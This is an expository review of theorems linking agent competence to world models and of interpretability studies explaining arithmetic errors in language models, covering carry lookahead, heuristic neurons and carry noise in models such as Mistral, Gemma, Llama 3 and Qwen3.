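The estimate comes from a series of bets. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than *k* times. The agent's first press shows which outcome it is betting on.

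| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

As *k* rises, a perfect agent switches from the right button to the left at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound depends on *δ*. Each push adds two steps to the goal (returning to push the door, and the result), so ten pushes and a button make a depth of 21. If *δ* is 0.2, the estimate can be off by at most 0.16 with ten pushes and 0.05 with 100.

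For any fixed failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper. This suggests that even an agent that usually fails must have a nearly perfect model, but only if the same limit on its failure rate holds at every depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is impossible for an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. For any limit below 1, the agent's failure rate exceeds it on some goal at some depth.

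Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, if their failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the bets. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) adapts the theorem to models of part of an environment. All three still require the agent to be competent at a specified set of goals.

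### Short-sighted goals and changed environments

The theorem doesn't cover agents that have to achieve every goal immediately after their first action. An observer can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever that effect is, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of *P*. An agent with only these immediate goals can therefore succeed without a world model.

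An earlier theorem is about changes to the environment instead of new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that keeps its losses small under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the decision doesn't affect them. These include ordinary prediction tasks, so in this respect the theorem is closer to what language models do. But the proof needs the agent's policy for every change in a very large set, including random mixtures of changes. An agent without an approximate causal model must do badly under at least one of them.

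### Turning the theorem round

The 2025 theorem also implies that if the estimate's error is larger than the bound for some depth and failure rate, the agent must exceed that failure rate on at least one goal of that depth or less.

This guarantees only that a bad goal exists somewhere in an enormous class, but the proof uses only the bets about one transition, so we can find the bad goal among them. Suppose an agent facing 100 pushes of the sticky door switches at *k* = 50, so the observer's estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.7. At *k* = 50 the agent bets that the door will open at most 50 times, which has a chance of less than one in ten thousand, while the other bet was almost certain to win. If the agent keeps betting the same way as *k* rises, it also takes the worse bet at every value from 51 to 69. In general, when the estimate is off by more than the bound allows, the agent fails at the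 bet where it switches if the estimate is too low, and at the bet just before if it is too high.

The result is stronger in an environment without chance, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. *P* is then 0 or 1, so the bound is zero for any failure rate below 1. If the observer recovers even one wrong transition, there must be a goal that the agent is certain to miss but could have been certain to achieve.

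However, this way of finding failures is close to circular. The observer infers the agent's wrong estimate from the same bets that the agent is predicted to lose, and needs to know the true probability to recognise that the estimate is wrong. The bets are also unusual tasks, and an agent that misjudges how often the door opens may still get through every time by pushing until it opens.

Failure also doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could have a good model but plan badly, in which case their method might not recover the model. They tested the method on agents that had learned from random walks through an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. With bets of up to 50 repetitions,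 the average error in a transition probability was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000.

Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time, so the agent doesn't need to be competent everywhere. In a maze with 625 states, they compared an agent's bets about each transition with the true probability. They placed a key and a door at transitions that passed this check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. The check therefore predicted where the agent would struggle. Lu and colleagues make no general claim about what causes failures at unchecked or failed transitions, because either the agent's model or its planning could be at fault.

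### Why the theorem doesn't cover next-token predictors

A next-token predictor isn't given goals. Given the prompt "38 + 46 =", Llama 3 8B assigns probabilities to the next token. Nobody can offer Othello-GPT a choice between two buttons. A chatbot that follows instructions can accept goals, but the theorem would apply to how well it pursues them in some environment, not to how it adds numbers when the prompt contains only a sum.

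*From Tokens to States* (2026) treats text itself as the environment, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. An action then only adds a token to the text, so a perfect model of this environment would contain no arithmetic. It would contain the fact that appending "84" to "38 + 46 =" produces "38 + 46 = 84", and also that appending "85" produces "38 + 46 = 85". Text that only grows also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. So does a single game of Othello, because discs never leave the board.

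Even with a suitable environment, the exception for short-sighted goals might apply to Othello-GPT, because it is trained to predict one move at a time. That is much closer to a goal for the next step than to a long sequence of goals.

People also use "world model" for many things, including predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues mean a predictor of how actions change the state. They explicitly distinguish this from a representation of the state alone, such as the board representation that Li and colleagues found in Othello-GPT. A model could represent the current board very well without being able to predict the board after each possible move.

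The theorem recovers a world model from an agent's behaviour, however the agent produces it, and this is the most serious obstacle to arguing that a model will fail because it uses heuristics. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. If an agent makes the right bets by following a thousand narrow rules, it has a world model in their sense. So an agent can have both a bag of heuristics and a world model, and finding heuristics inside a network doesn't prove that the network will fail. We would also have to show that the rules together give wrong answers somewhere, which is what we wanted to predict.

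### Inputs treated alike

The simpler argument is that if a mechanism gives the same output for two inputs with different correct answers, it is wrong on at least one of them. This holds without any assumptions about goals or an environment.

Take a rule that chooses the first digit of a sum by looking only at the hundreds and tens:

| | 147 + 255 | 147 + 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
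| Tens | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 |
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12, carry 1 | 7 + 2 = 9, no carry |
| Answer | 402 | 399 |

This rule treats the two sums the same, so it must give the same first digit for both. If that digit is 3, the first answer is wrong, and if it is 4, the second is wrong. Any other digit is wrong for both. We can't tell from this argument which sum the model will get wrong.

Suppose a rule picks the first digit of a sum using only the information that the first number is in the 140s and the second is in the 250s. There are 100 such sums. The answer starts with 4 in the 45 sums where the units add up to 10 or more, and with 3 in the other 55. If the rule always picks the same digit, it gets at least 45 sums wrong, and picking at random would do no better on average. To predict which sums it gets wrong, we need to know which digit it picks. If it always picks 3, it will be wrong on exactly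 the 45 sums whose answers start with 4.

These errors could easily go unnoticed in an overall score. The units digits affect the carry into the hundreds only when the tens digits add up to 9, which happens in a tenth of sums with random digits. A rule that ignored the units and never carried in those cases would still get the carry into the hundreds right in 95.5% of sums.

Nayebi proves a version of this argument for agents that have to remember what happened earlier. Suppose an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two histories that end in the same observation, but a bet has a 75% chance of winning after one history and a 25% chance after the other. Whichever way the agent bets, it wins half the time on average when it could have won 75% of the time, so it loses a third of its achievable success. If opposite bets are certain to win after the two histories, it loses half. The theorem applies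 only to distinctions that the tasks test, since confusing two histories does no harm if no task depends on the difference between them.

This condition matters a great deal in board games. On Othello-GPT's board, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, so Black can open on C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 had stayed white, C4 and E6 would still be legal, but C6 would not. A model that couldn't tell these two boards apart could play C4 on both and never make an illegal move. If it had to give the right probability to every legal move, it would be wrong about C6 on at least one of the boards. Testing only the model's top choice can therefore miss a confusion that testing all its probabilities would find, in chess as well as Othello.

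The argument also requires the whole mechanism to treat the inputs alike, which is much harder to show than that one rule does. A model like Llama 3 8B, which produces 402 as a single token, can combine a rule for "about 400" with a rule for the last digit. The second rule separates 402 from 399 even if the first doesn't. A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the 3 or 4 first, so a rule that looks only one digit ahead could force an error. In Othello-GPT, neuron L1N421 doesn't depend on who owns the disc on B4, but later layers corrected the mistakes this caused.

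Two inputs are also unlikely ever to produce exactly the same activity in a real network, so researchers would have to show that the difference doesn't affect the answer. For example, they could run a model on 147 + 255, replace everything it has computed about the units with activity from 147 + 252, and check whether its preference between 3 and 4 as the first digit changes. If it doesn't change for this pair or others like it, the model probably isn't using the units to choose that digit.

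### Four standards for a prediction of failure

An explanation of a model's errors can sound convincing without predicting any of them. Four standards help to identify explanations that do predict errors, and the sums in the 140s and 250s show what each standard requires.

- **Naming the failure set before testing.** With thousands of neurons to choose from, a researcher can probably find some faulty rule to explain almost any error afterwards. Here the prediction would be a list of the 45 sums whose units carry, written down before anyone looks at the model's answers to them.
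- **Naming the error rate.** "The model will struggle with these sums" is compatible with one error in a thousand. A rule that always chooses 3 should get all 45 wrong and the other 55 right. If the model gets only 20 of the 45 wrong, this rule can't be the whole mechanism.
- **Moving the errors by changing the mechanism.** If the model fails because it ignores the units, giving the relevant component information about them should fix those 45 sums and leave the others alone. Without such a test, the sums may be hard for another reason, such as being rare in the training data.
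- **Ruling out rival accounts.** Almost any theory on which carrying is difficult predicts more errors among the 45 sums than among the 55. A rule that never carries makes the more distinctive prediction that the first digit will be too low and never too high. Random noise should cause errors in both directions.

Earlier findings meet these standards only in part. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues don't meet the third standard, because they caused new errors instead of changing the ones the intact model makes. GPT-J's tendency to be off by exactly 10 doesn't meet the fourth, because both the Clock and a bag of remainder rules predict it. The maze experiment by Lu and colleagues meets the first, because they chose the difficult locations before sending the agent there. But they found those locations by testing the agent's choices against the true probabilities, and a prediction based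 on heuristics would have to come from the model's internal mechanism.

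## Does a one-digit lookahead rule say which sums will be wrong?

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time has to start with the leftmost digit, which depends on all the others. Someone adding 147 and 255 on paper works from the right and knows each carry before needing it, but the model has to write the 4 of 402 before it has written the tens or units digit.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models predict each carry from the next column alone, and guess when that column doesn't settle it. This rule is simple enough that we can list in advance the sums a model should get wrong, which makes the paper the clearest attempt so far to predict arithmetic errors from a mechanism.

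Transformers in general don't need the shortcut. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small model, trained only to add, that is unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry runs through several columns. But *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 29 small models that add accurately. It uses activation patching on four of them to confirm that those four resolve such carries internally. If large models trained on ordinary text can't do this, it is because of what they learned.

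### Reading digits before the model writes them

Baeumel and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that read and write numbers digit by digit, and Llama 3 8B, which can write three digits as one token. They gave the models sums of two three-digit numbers with three-digit answers. They trained linear probes to predict each digit of the correct answer from a model's activity at the last token before its answer. Each layer and digit had a separate probe, trained on 4,500 sums and tested on another 500.

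In Llama 3 the probes could read all three digits, as expected for a model about to write all three at once. In Mistral and Gemma they read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer, where guessing would give 10%. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that these two models look ahead only as far as the tens at this point.

The probes can't support that conclusion, because they tested for the units digit of the answer, which the model doesn't need in order to write the hundreds digit. All it needs from the units is whether they carry. If its activity encoded only that about the units, the best possible probe would predict 0 whenever there was a carry and 9 whenever there wasn't, since these are the most common units digits in the two cases. It would be right for 19% of random pairs. A score below 24% could therefore come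 from a model that encodes the carry perfectly.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present, as they did with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe on three-digit additions failed to recover the first digit of the answer the model was about to write.

### The rule for guessing a carry

The probes are still a reasonable source for a hypothesis. Let *k* be the number of numbers to add, and *t* the column sum one place to the right of the digit that the model is about to write. The largest carry that could come into that column is

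*c*max = ⌊9*k* ÷ 10⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The rule then works out the carry twice, once as if nothing came in from further right and once as if the maximum did:

guessed carry = ⌊*t* ÷ 10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*max) ÷ 10⌋, each with probability ½

If both calculations give the same carry, the rule is certain to be right. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Rounding down 13 ÷ 10 and 14 ÷ 10 gives 1 both times, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the two calculations give 0 and 1. The carry is then chosen at random, so the hundreds digit comes out as 3 or 4.

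With two numbers, 9 is the only doubtful column sum. Adding more numbers creates more doubtful sums, because the carry from the right can be larger. With four numbers, they are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 if the units carry nothing and 3 if they carry the maximum. The hundreds add up to 6, so the rule gives 8 or 9 as the hundreds digit. The units add up to 21, which brings the tens to 30, so the right answer is 901.

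### Where the errors fall

Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on two-number sums with five sets of 100 problems, which cover every way in which a carry can or can't reach the hundreds. In three of the sets the tens column settles the carry. In the other two it adds up to 9. A revised version of the study, also by Baeumel and colleagues, replaces Gemma-7B with two newer models from the same family, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the percentages of first digits that each model got right:

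| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens not 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Only the units carry | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| The tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

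The errors fall almost entirely where the rule predicts. All 52 of Mistral's wrong first digits are in the last two rows. This counts as a successful prediction, because the rule identified these sums before the models answered them. The rule also predicts more than the general difficulty of carrying. The models often got the sums in the last row wrong even though those sums involve no carry, and a carry from the units into the tens caused hardly any errors when it went no further.

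Llama 3 8B got every first digit right in both doubtful sets. It writes 401 as a single token, so it doesn't have to write the 4 before the other digits. Mistral and Gemma, for whatever reason, don't follow a carry through two columns, but Llama 3 does so within a token.

The rule describes the wrong answers themselves less well. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model following the rule would write 3 as the first digit, then include the carry from the units and write 0 and 1, giving 301. Baeumel and colleagues found that the models tend to write 391. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a wrong first digit of 4 leads to 400 rather than 498. The models seem to produce later digits that keep the whole number close to the right answer. A rule about columns doesn't explain that, but a separate estimate of the answer's size, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, might.

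### The units still count

The rule predicts how often errors occur as well as where, but the rates in the table don't match its prediction. If the models guessed at random, they would score 50% in each of the last two rows, but they scored between 68% and 94%.

The models may not guess "carry" and "no carry" equally often. Gemma-2-9B does better when there is a carry, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it tends to add one when the lookahead leaves the carry uncertain. But a biased guess can't make the rule fit the results. A model that ignores the units treats the sums in the fourth and fifth rows alike, so it must add a carry equally often in both. If it adds one 70% of the time, it gets 70% right in the fourth row and 30% in the fifth. Whatever the bias, the two scores have to add up to about 100%, allowing for chance and any differences between the other digits in the two sets.

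They add up to 143% for Gemma-2-2B, 148% for Mistral, 167% for Gemma-7B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. So all four models make some use of the units when they write the hundreds digit, which a strict one-digit lookahead rules out. Mistral behaves roughly as if it used the units in half of the doubtful sums and guessed in the rest. For Gemma-2-9B the share would be about three-quarters. A rule in which the models use the next digit reliably and the one after it less reliably would fit these numbers much better than a one-digit lookahead.

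### From two numbers to eleven

Baeumel and colleagues also turned the rule into a prediction of overall accuracy. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, which makes 19 possible column sums. The rule is always right for 18 of them and half right for the other:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 19 = 97.4%

For four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column sums are doubtful, which gives 87.8%. Both figures are the same in the preprint and the revised version.

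This calculation wrongly treats all column sums as equally likely. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, for example, but only one pair adds up to 0. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 in 10% of two-number sums, so the rule should get 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, of first digits right. For four numbers, column sums that leave the carry in doubt come up 30% of the time, and the predicted accuracy falls to 85%. In general, the last digit of a random column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and *c*max of those ten digits leave the carry in doubt, so the recalculated accuracy is 1 − *c*max ÷ 20.

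Sums of four three-digit numbers mostly have four digits, so the model starts with the thousands digit and the doubtful column is the hundreds. The study used numbers from 100 to 899, which limits the hundreds digits to 1 through 8, but the hundreds column sum is still doubtful 30.2% of the time.

The researchers gave the models 5,000 problems for each length from 2 to 11 numbers. These are the results from the preprint for prompts without a solved example, as percentages of correct first digits:

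| Numbers added | Rule, column sums equally likely | Rule, random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65 | 43.6 | 15.8 |
| 11 | 55.0 | 55 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

(For 11 numbers the study prints 54.0%, but its own fraction comes to 55%.)

The recalculation brings the rule's predictions closer to Mistral's accuracy on short sums but further from Gemma's on sums of two numbers. Neither calculation fits both models. The preprint describes the match on two numbers as almost exact, and both versions of the paper conclude that accuracy declines "precisely at the rate the heuristic predicts". That is too strong, because the models' accuracy is about 10 points below the rule's predictions with six numbers and much further below with eight.

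Scores were higher when the prompt began with one solved example. For sums of four numbers, Mistral's score rose to 81.4% and Gemma's to 90.7%. Gemma's score is above the rule's prediction on either calculation, although Baeumel and colleagues present the rule as an upper bound on what models can do. Their November 2025 abstract still describes it that way. In the revised version, Gemma-2-9B gets 98.8% of two-number sums right without an example and 99.2% with one, both above the rule's limit of 97.4%.

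The rule's accuracy is not an upper bound for one-digit lookahead, because the rule guesses carries badly. When four numbers are added and the tens column's sum ends in 9, any carry from the units increases the carry into the hundreds, and four random units digits produce one 93% of the time. If the sum ends in 7, it takes a carry of 3, which happens only 2% of the time. A model that used only the tens digits but chose the more likely carry would be guessing almost at random only when the sum ended in 8. It would get about 94% or 95% of first digits right with four numbers, and over 90% even with eleven.

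With one-digit lookahead and sensible guessing, a model would lose very little accuracy on long sums, so the steep decline must come mostly from poor guessing or from something else. With 11 numbers the answer averages about 5,500, and a model that wrote 5 every time would get the first digit right in almost half of the problems. Mistral, without an example, got it right in 5.4%. Baeumel and colleagues accept that the rule doesn't explain the shortfall on sums of 8 to 11 numbers, and suspect that the training data contained few such sums. Alternatively, the models may be unable to add up a column of that many digits reliably, which would cause errors even with the correct carry.

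### Six digits in two tokens

Baeumel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B's lookahead by having it add pairs of six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two tokens of three digits each. To get the first token of the answer right, the model has to include any carry from the second half of the sum into the thousands. A one-digit lookahead uses the hundreds digits to predict that carry, but not the tens or units.

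They built three sets of 100 sums. The first had no carries and no column that added up to 9, such as 111,234 + 111,514. In the second, the hundreds carried by themselves, as in 111,721 + 111,435. In the third, the hundreds added up to 9 and carried only because of a carry from the tens, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in the third set, as the rule predicts. This result is informative because the model handles three digits at a time, so it might have looked ahead by a whole token.

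The preprint left open whether larger models look further ahead. The revised version tests Llama 3 70B and reports exactly the same behaviour, but its results only partly fit the rule. The larger model got the thousands digit right in 79% of the sums without carries, 67% of those with a direct carry and 48% of those with a carry from further back. The drop from 67% to 48% fits the rule, but the drop from 79% to 67% doesn't, because the rule can determine a direct carry with certainty. The model also got the thousands digit wrong in about a fifth of the sums without carries, which no lookahead rule explains.

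The three sets also leave out sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no carry from the tens. With them, we could check whether the accuracies with and without a carry add up to 100%, as they must if the model ignores the tens. Without them, we can't tell whether the model guesses, follows distant carries with partial success, or assumes no carry whenever a column adds up to 9.

### Changing the carry from inside

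The evidence for the mechanism so far is a probe and a pattern of errors. The revised version adds an intervention on Gemma-2-9B, using the groups of neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* had linked to individual digit positions. *Modular Arithmetic* found a clear group for the hundreds in this model, a weaker one for the tens and none for the units, which looks a lot like a one-digit lookahead.

The experiment starts from a sum without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578. Just before the model writes the 5, the researchers replace the activity of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with their activity from a sum whose tens carry, such as 347 + 482 = 829. If these neurons supply the carry, the model should now write 6. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8. Nearly all of the lost probability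 went to the predicted digit, which is strong evidence that the tens neurons help determine the carry.

But any model that adds correctly must use the tens to decide the carry, however many digits it looks ahead. The one-digit lookahead rule differs in giving the units no influence on the hundreds digit, which this experiment doesn't test. Swapping the units' activity between 147 + 255 and 147 + 252 would test this. It would be odd to find no effect in Gemma-2-9B, since it got 94% of the sums with a carry from the units right. Information about the units must reach the hundreds digit somehow, even if no group of neurons specialises in it.

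The intervention also turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Baeumel and colleagues didn't try to correct errors such as 246 + 155 = 391 by supplying the carry from the units digit. They leave ways of lengthening the lookahead to future work, and suggest that training on tasks that require a longer lookahead might help.

### Other explanations, and newer models

The sums that the rule marks as doubtful also all have answers within ten of a multiple of 100. When the tens digits add up to 9, the answer ends in 90 to 99 if the units don't carry and in 00 to 08 if they do. A model that estimated the size of the answer, with some error, would therefore also be prone to mix up 3 and 4 as the first digit of 398 or 401. Pairs of sums with the same answer would help to separate the two explanations. Both 246 + 155 and 251 + 150 make 401, but the tens digits add up to 9 in the first and 10 in the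 second, so only the first should be hard under the lookahead rule. The easy sets probably contain some sums like the second, and the models made almost no errors on those sets, which favours an explanation based on columns, although the study doesn't report such sums separately.

An account in which the model tracks, with some noise, how close a column is to carrying would predict errors in the same places. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *The Shape of Addition* for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, which they tested on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They find that the model's activity varies smoothly with a quantity that combines all the columns further right, not just the next one. Each column counts for a tenth as much as the one to its left, so the next column alone determines most of the quantity, and the finding doesn't quite refute the one-digit rule. But a quantity like this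 fits the partial use of the units in Mistral and Gemma better than a lookahead that stops after one digit.

Qwen3-4B is the newest model in this work, but Wen and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between sums whose tens digits add up to 9 with and without a carry. Baeumel and colleagues tested only addition, and say they don't know whether the limit extends to subtraction or whether models look ahead similarly little in other tasks that depend on later text.

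## Are arithmetic errors missing rules, weak votes or noise?

The lookahead rule covers only models that have to write the start of an answer before the rest. Llama 3 8B writes answers below a thousand as a single token and still gets some of them wrong. If it answers by adding up many narrow rules, it could fail because too few rules cover a problem, or because the rules that do cover it give the right answer too little support. A model, including one that writes digit by digit, could also track the right quantity with small errors. These can change the answer only when the quantity is close to a threshold, such as the one between carrying and not carrying.

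### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

Nikankin and colleagues tested the first two explanations on Llama 3 8B. They randomly sampled 50 prompts the model gets right and 50 it gets wrong, and counted the neurons whose labelled rules fit each prompt. The prompts it gets wrong had more matching neurons on average, whereas a shortage of rules should have left them with fewer.

They then added up how much all the rule neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how much its output vector favours that answer. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the right answer poorly, not because it lacks rules.

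The first result counts against a general shortage of rules, but a model could still lack one particular rule, and counting neurons can't reveal that. For example, a subtraction problem can match dozens of rules about size and evenness but none that separates 158 from 168.

The second result is weak because the difference is small and the paper gives no significance test for it. Almost any mechanism would also produce a difference in this direction, since the model answers wrongly when another number outscores the right one. The total leaves out the support for that other number, even though the answer depends on which of the two has more. If the rules give the correct answer, 158, a logit of 20, the model is right when 168 gets 19 and wrong when 168 gets 21.

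The two groups may also contain different mixes of operators. Llama 3 8B gets 16% of multiplications wrong but only 3% of additions. In an equal sample of the four operators, multiplications would make up over half of the errors and less than a quarter of the correct answers. Each operator has its own circuit, so this difference alone could change both the number of matching neurons and their total support.

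Even a large difference in support wouldn't predict errors in advance, because to measure it a researcher has to run the model on the prompt and know the correct answer. The researcher could instead add up the neurons' support for every candidate answer and see which has the most, but that is just a slower way to get the model's answer.

The evidence for weak votes is better when errors depend on wording. Naganna and colleagues repaired most of those errors by changing only how strongly existing neurons fired.

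### A carry close to the border

Wen and colleagues offer a noise account of addition in models that write one digit at a time. For the digit that the model is about to write, they define the carry potential Φ from the column sums further right:

Φ = *r*₁ ÷ 10 + *r*₂ ÷ 100 + *r*₃ ÷ 1,000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the column sum one place to the right, *r*₂ the next one, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

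The account supposes that the model estimates Φ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ and then rounds down. If *d* is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(*d* ÷ σ) + Q((1 − *d*) ÷ σ)

where Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. It is 50% for *z* = 0, 16% for 1 and 2% for 2. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under Φ, so that the model misses a carry. The second covers estimates that reach the next whole number, so that the model adds a carry that isn't there. A plot of the error rate against Φ should therefore have a peak at every whole number and a flat floor in between, a shape that Wen and colleagues compare to a bathtub.

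They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so every digit they analysed followed only correct digits. The errors did cluster around whole numbers. With σ at about 0.05, the curve accounts for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80).

Wen and colleagues chose that σ to fit the same data, so the width of the peaks only describes those data. Their position is a real prediction because it doesn't depend on σ. The pattern recurs in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers, with σ again about 0.05, and in Gemma 3 4B, with σ of 0.07, although the fit is somewhat looser (R² of about 0.7).

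The noise grows as more numbers are added. In Qwen3-4B, σ rises from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. If potentials are spread evenly between whole numbers, the formula implies an average error rate of about 0.8σ per digit, or 4%, 10% and 20%. But the account has no rule for how fast σ should grow, so someone who had tested only sums of three numbers could not have used it to predict the error rate for five.

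"Noise" here means whatever makes Qwen3-4B get one sum with a potential of 0.98 wrong and another with the same potential right. It doesn't mean chance, because the model always picked its highest-scoring token in these tests and so should give the same answer whenever it sees the same sum. The account can give an error rate for a group of such sums, but it can't predict which ones will fail.

Training can apparently remove much of the noise. Wen and colleagues also examined small transformers trained only on arithmetic. A partly trained one showed the same peaks, while in a fully trained one the internal states for different digits were more clearly separated.

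### Where noise and lookahead disagree

The lookahead rule guesses whenever the next column leaves the carry open, whatever lies further right. Under the noise account, the columns further right matter because they move the potential towards the border or away from it. For the hundreds digit in sums of two numbers, the accounts give these error rates:

| Sum | Tens add up to | Units add up to | Φ | Lookahead rule | Noise of 0.05 |
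|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 + 150 = 390 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 244 + 154 = 398 | 9 | 8 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 245 + 155 = 400 | 9 | 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 249 + 159 = 408 | 9 | 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 249 + 149 = 398 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 251 + 150 = 401 | 10 | 1 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

The accounts' predictions differ most in the last two rows. In both, the tens digits determine the carry, so the lookahead rule predicts no errors, but noise would make these sums about as hard as the one in the second row.

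Baeumel and colleagues sorted the sums in their lookahead study by the kind of carry, not by potential, so their results can't settle the matter directly. But we can calculate how accurate a model with noise of 0.05 would be on each set if the digits were otherwise random. When the tens digits add up to 9, it should get about 76% of first digits right without a carry from the units and 68% with one. Gemma-2-2B scored 75% and 68%. In the easy sets, this noise should cause two or three errors per hundred sums where a carry occurs, and the models made between zero and four.

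The match is partly luck, because the noise level comes from a different model and much longer sums. Wen and colleagues also found that the first and last digits of a sum fit the curve less well than the middle digits. Noise that pushes equally in both directions can't explain why Gemma-2-9B did better with a carry than without one, so that model would also need a bias towards carrying.

The lookahead rule and the noise account differ more on sums of three numbers. For these sums, the lookahead rule also guesses when the next column adds up to 8, so it predicts 50% errors at a potential of 0.80, whereas the noise account, with noise of 0.05, predicts about three errors in 100,000. Qwen3-4B's errors cluster tightly around whole numbers, which fits the noise account much better.

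### Changing the carry in Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues also tried to move the carry directly. They took columns whose sum ends in 3, which need a 4 if the carry is 1 and a 5 if it is 2. They averaged the model's final-layer activity in each case, and pushed individual runs along the line between the two averages. The size of the push needed to change the digit depended on how close the sum was to the border:

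| Φ | Right digit | Model's digit | Push needed to change the model's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 towards 5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 towards 4 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 towards 5 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 towards 4 |

This ordering fits the account, but it comes from only four sums. The intervention also comes just before the output. At that point, pushing the model from "about to write 4" towards "about to write 5" would change the digit under nearly any account of how the model reached its answer.

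A correction test gives more evidence about where the errors arise. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the model's activity and another to estimate the carry potential. If the model's digit didn't match the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It fixed about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged.

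A stricter version of the procedure, without the 0.1 margin, replaced each probe's estimate with the true value in turn. The true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. So the model's activity usually contains a good column sum and a less reliable carry. That fits its mistakes, 93% of which were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would cause. However, the probes are small neural networks trained on correct sums, so they may do some of the computation themselves.

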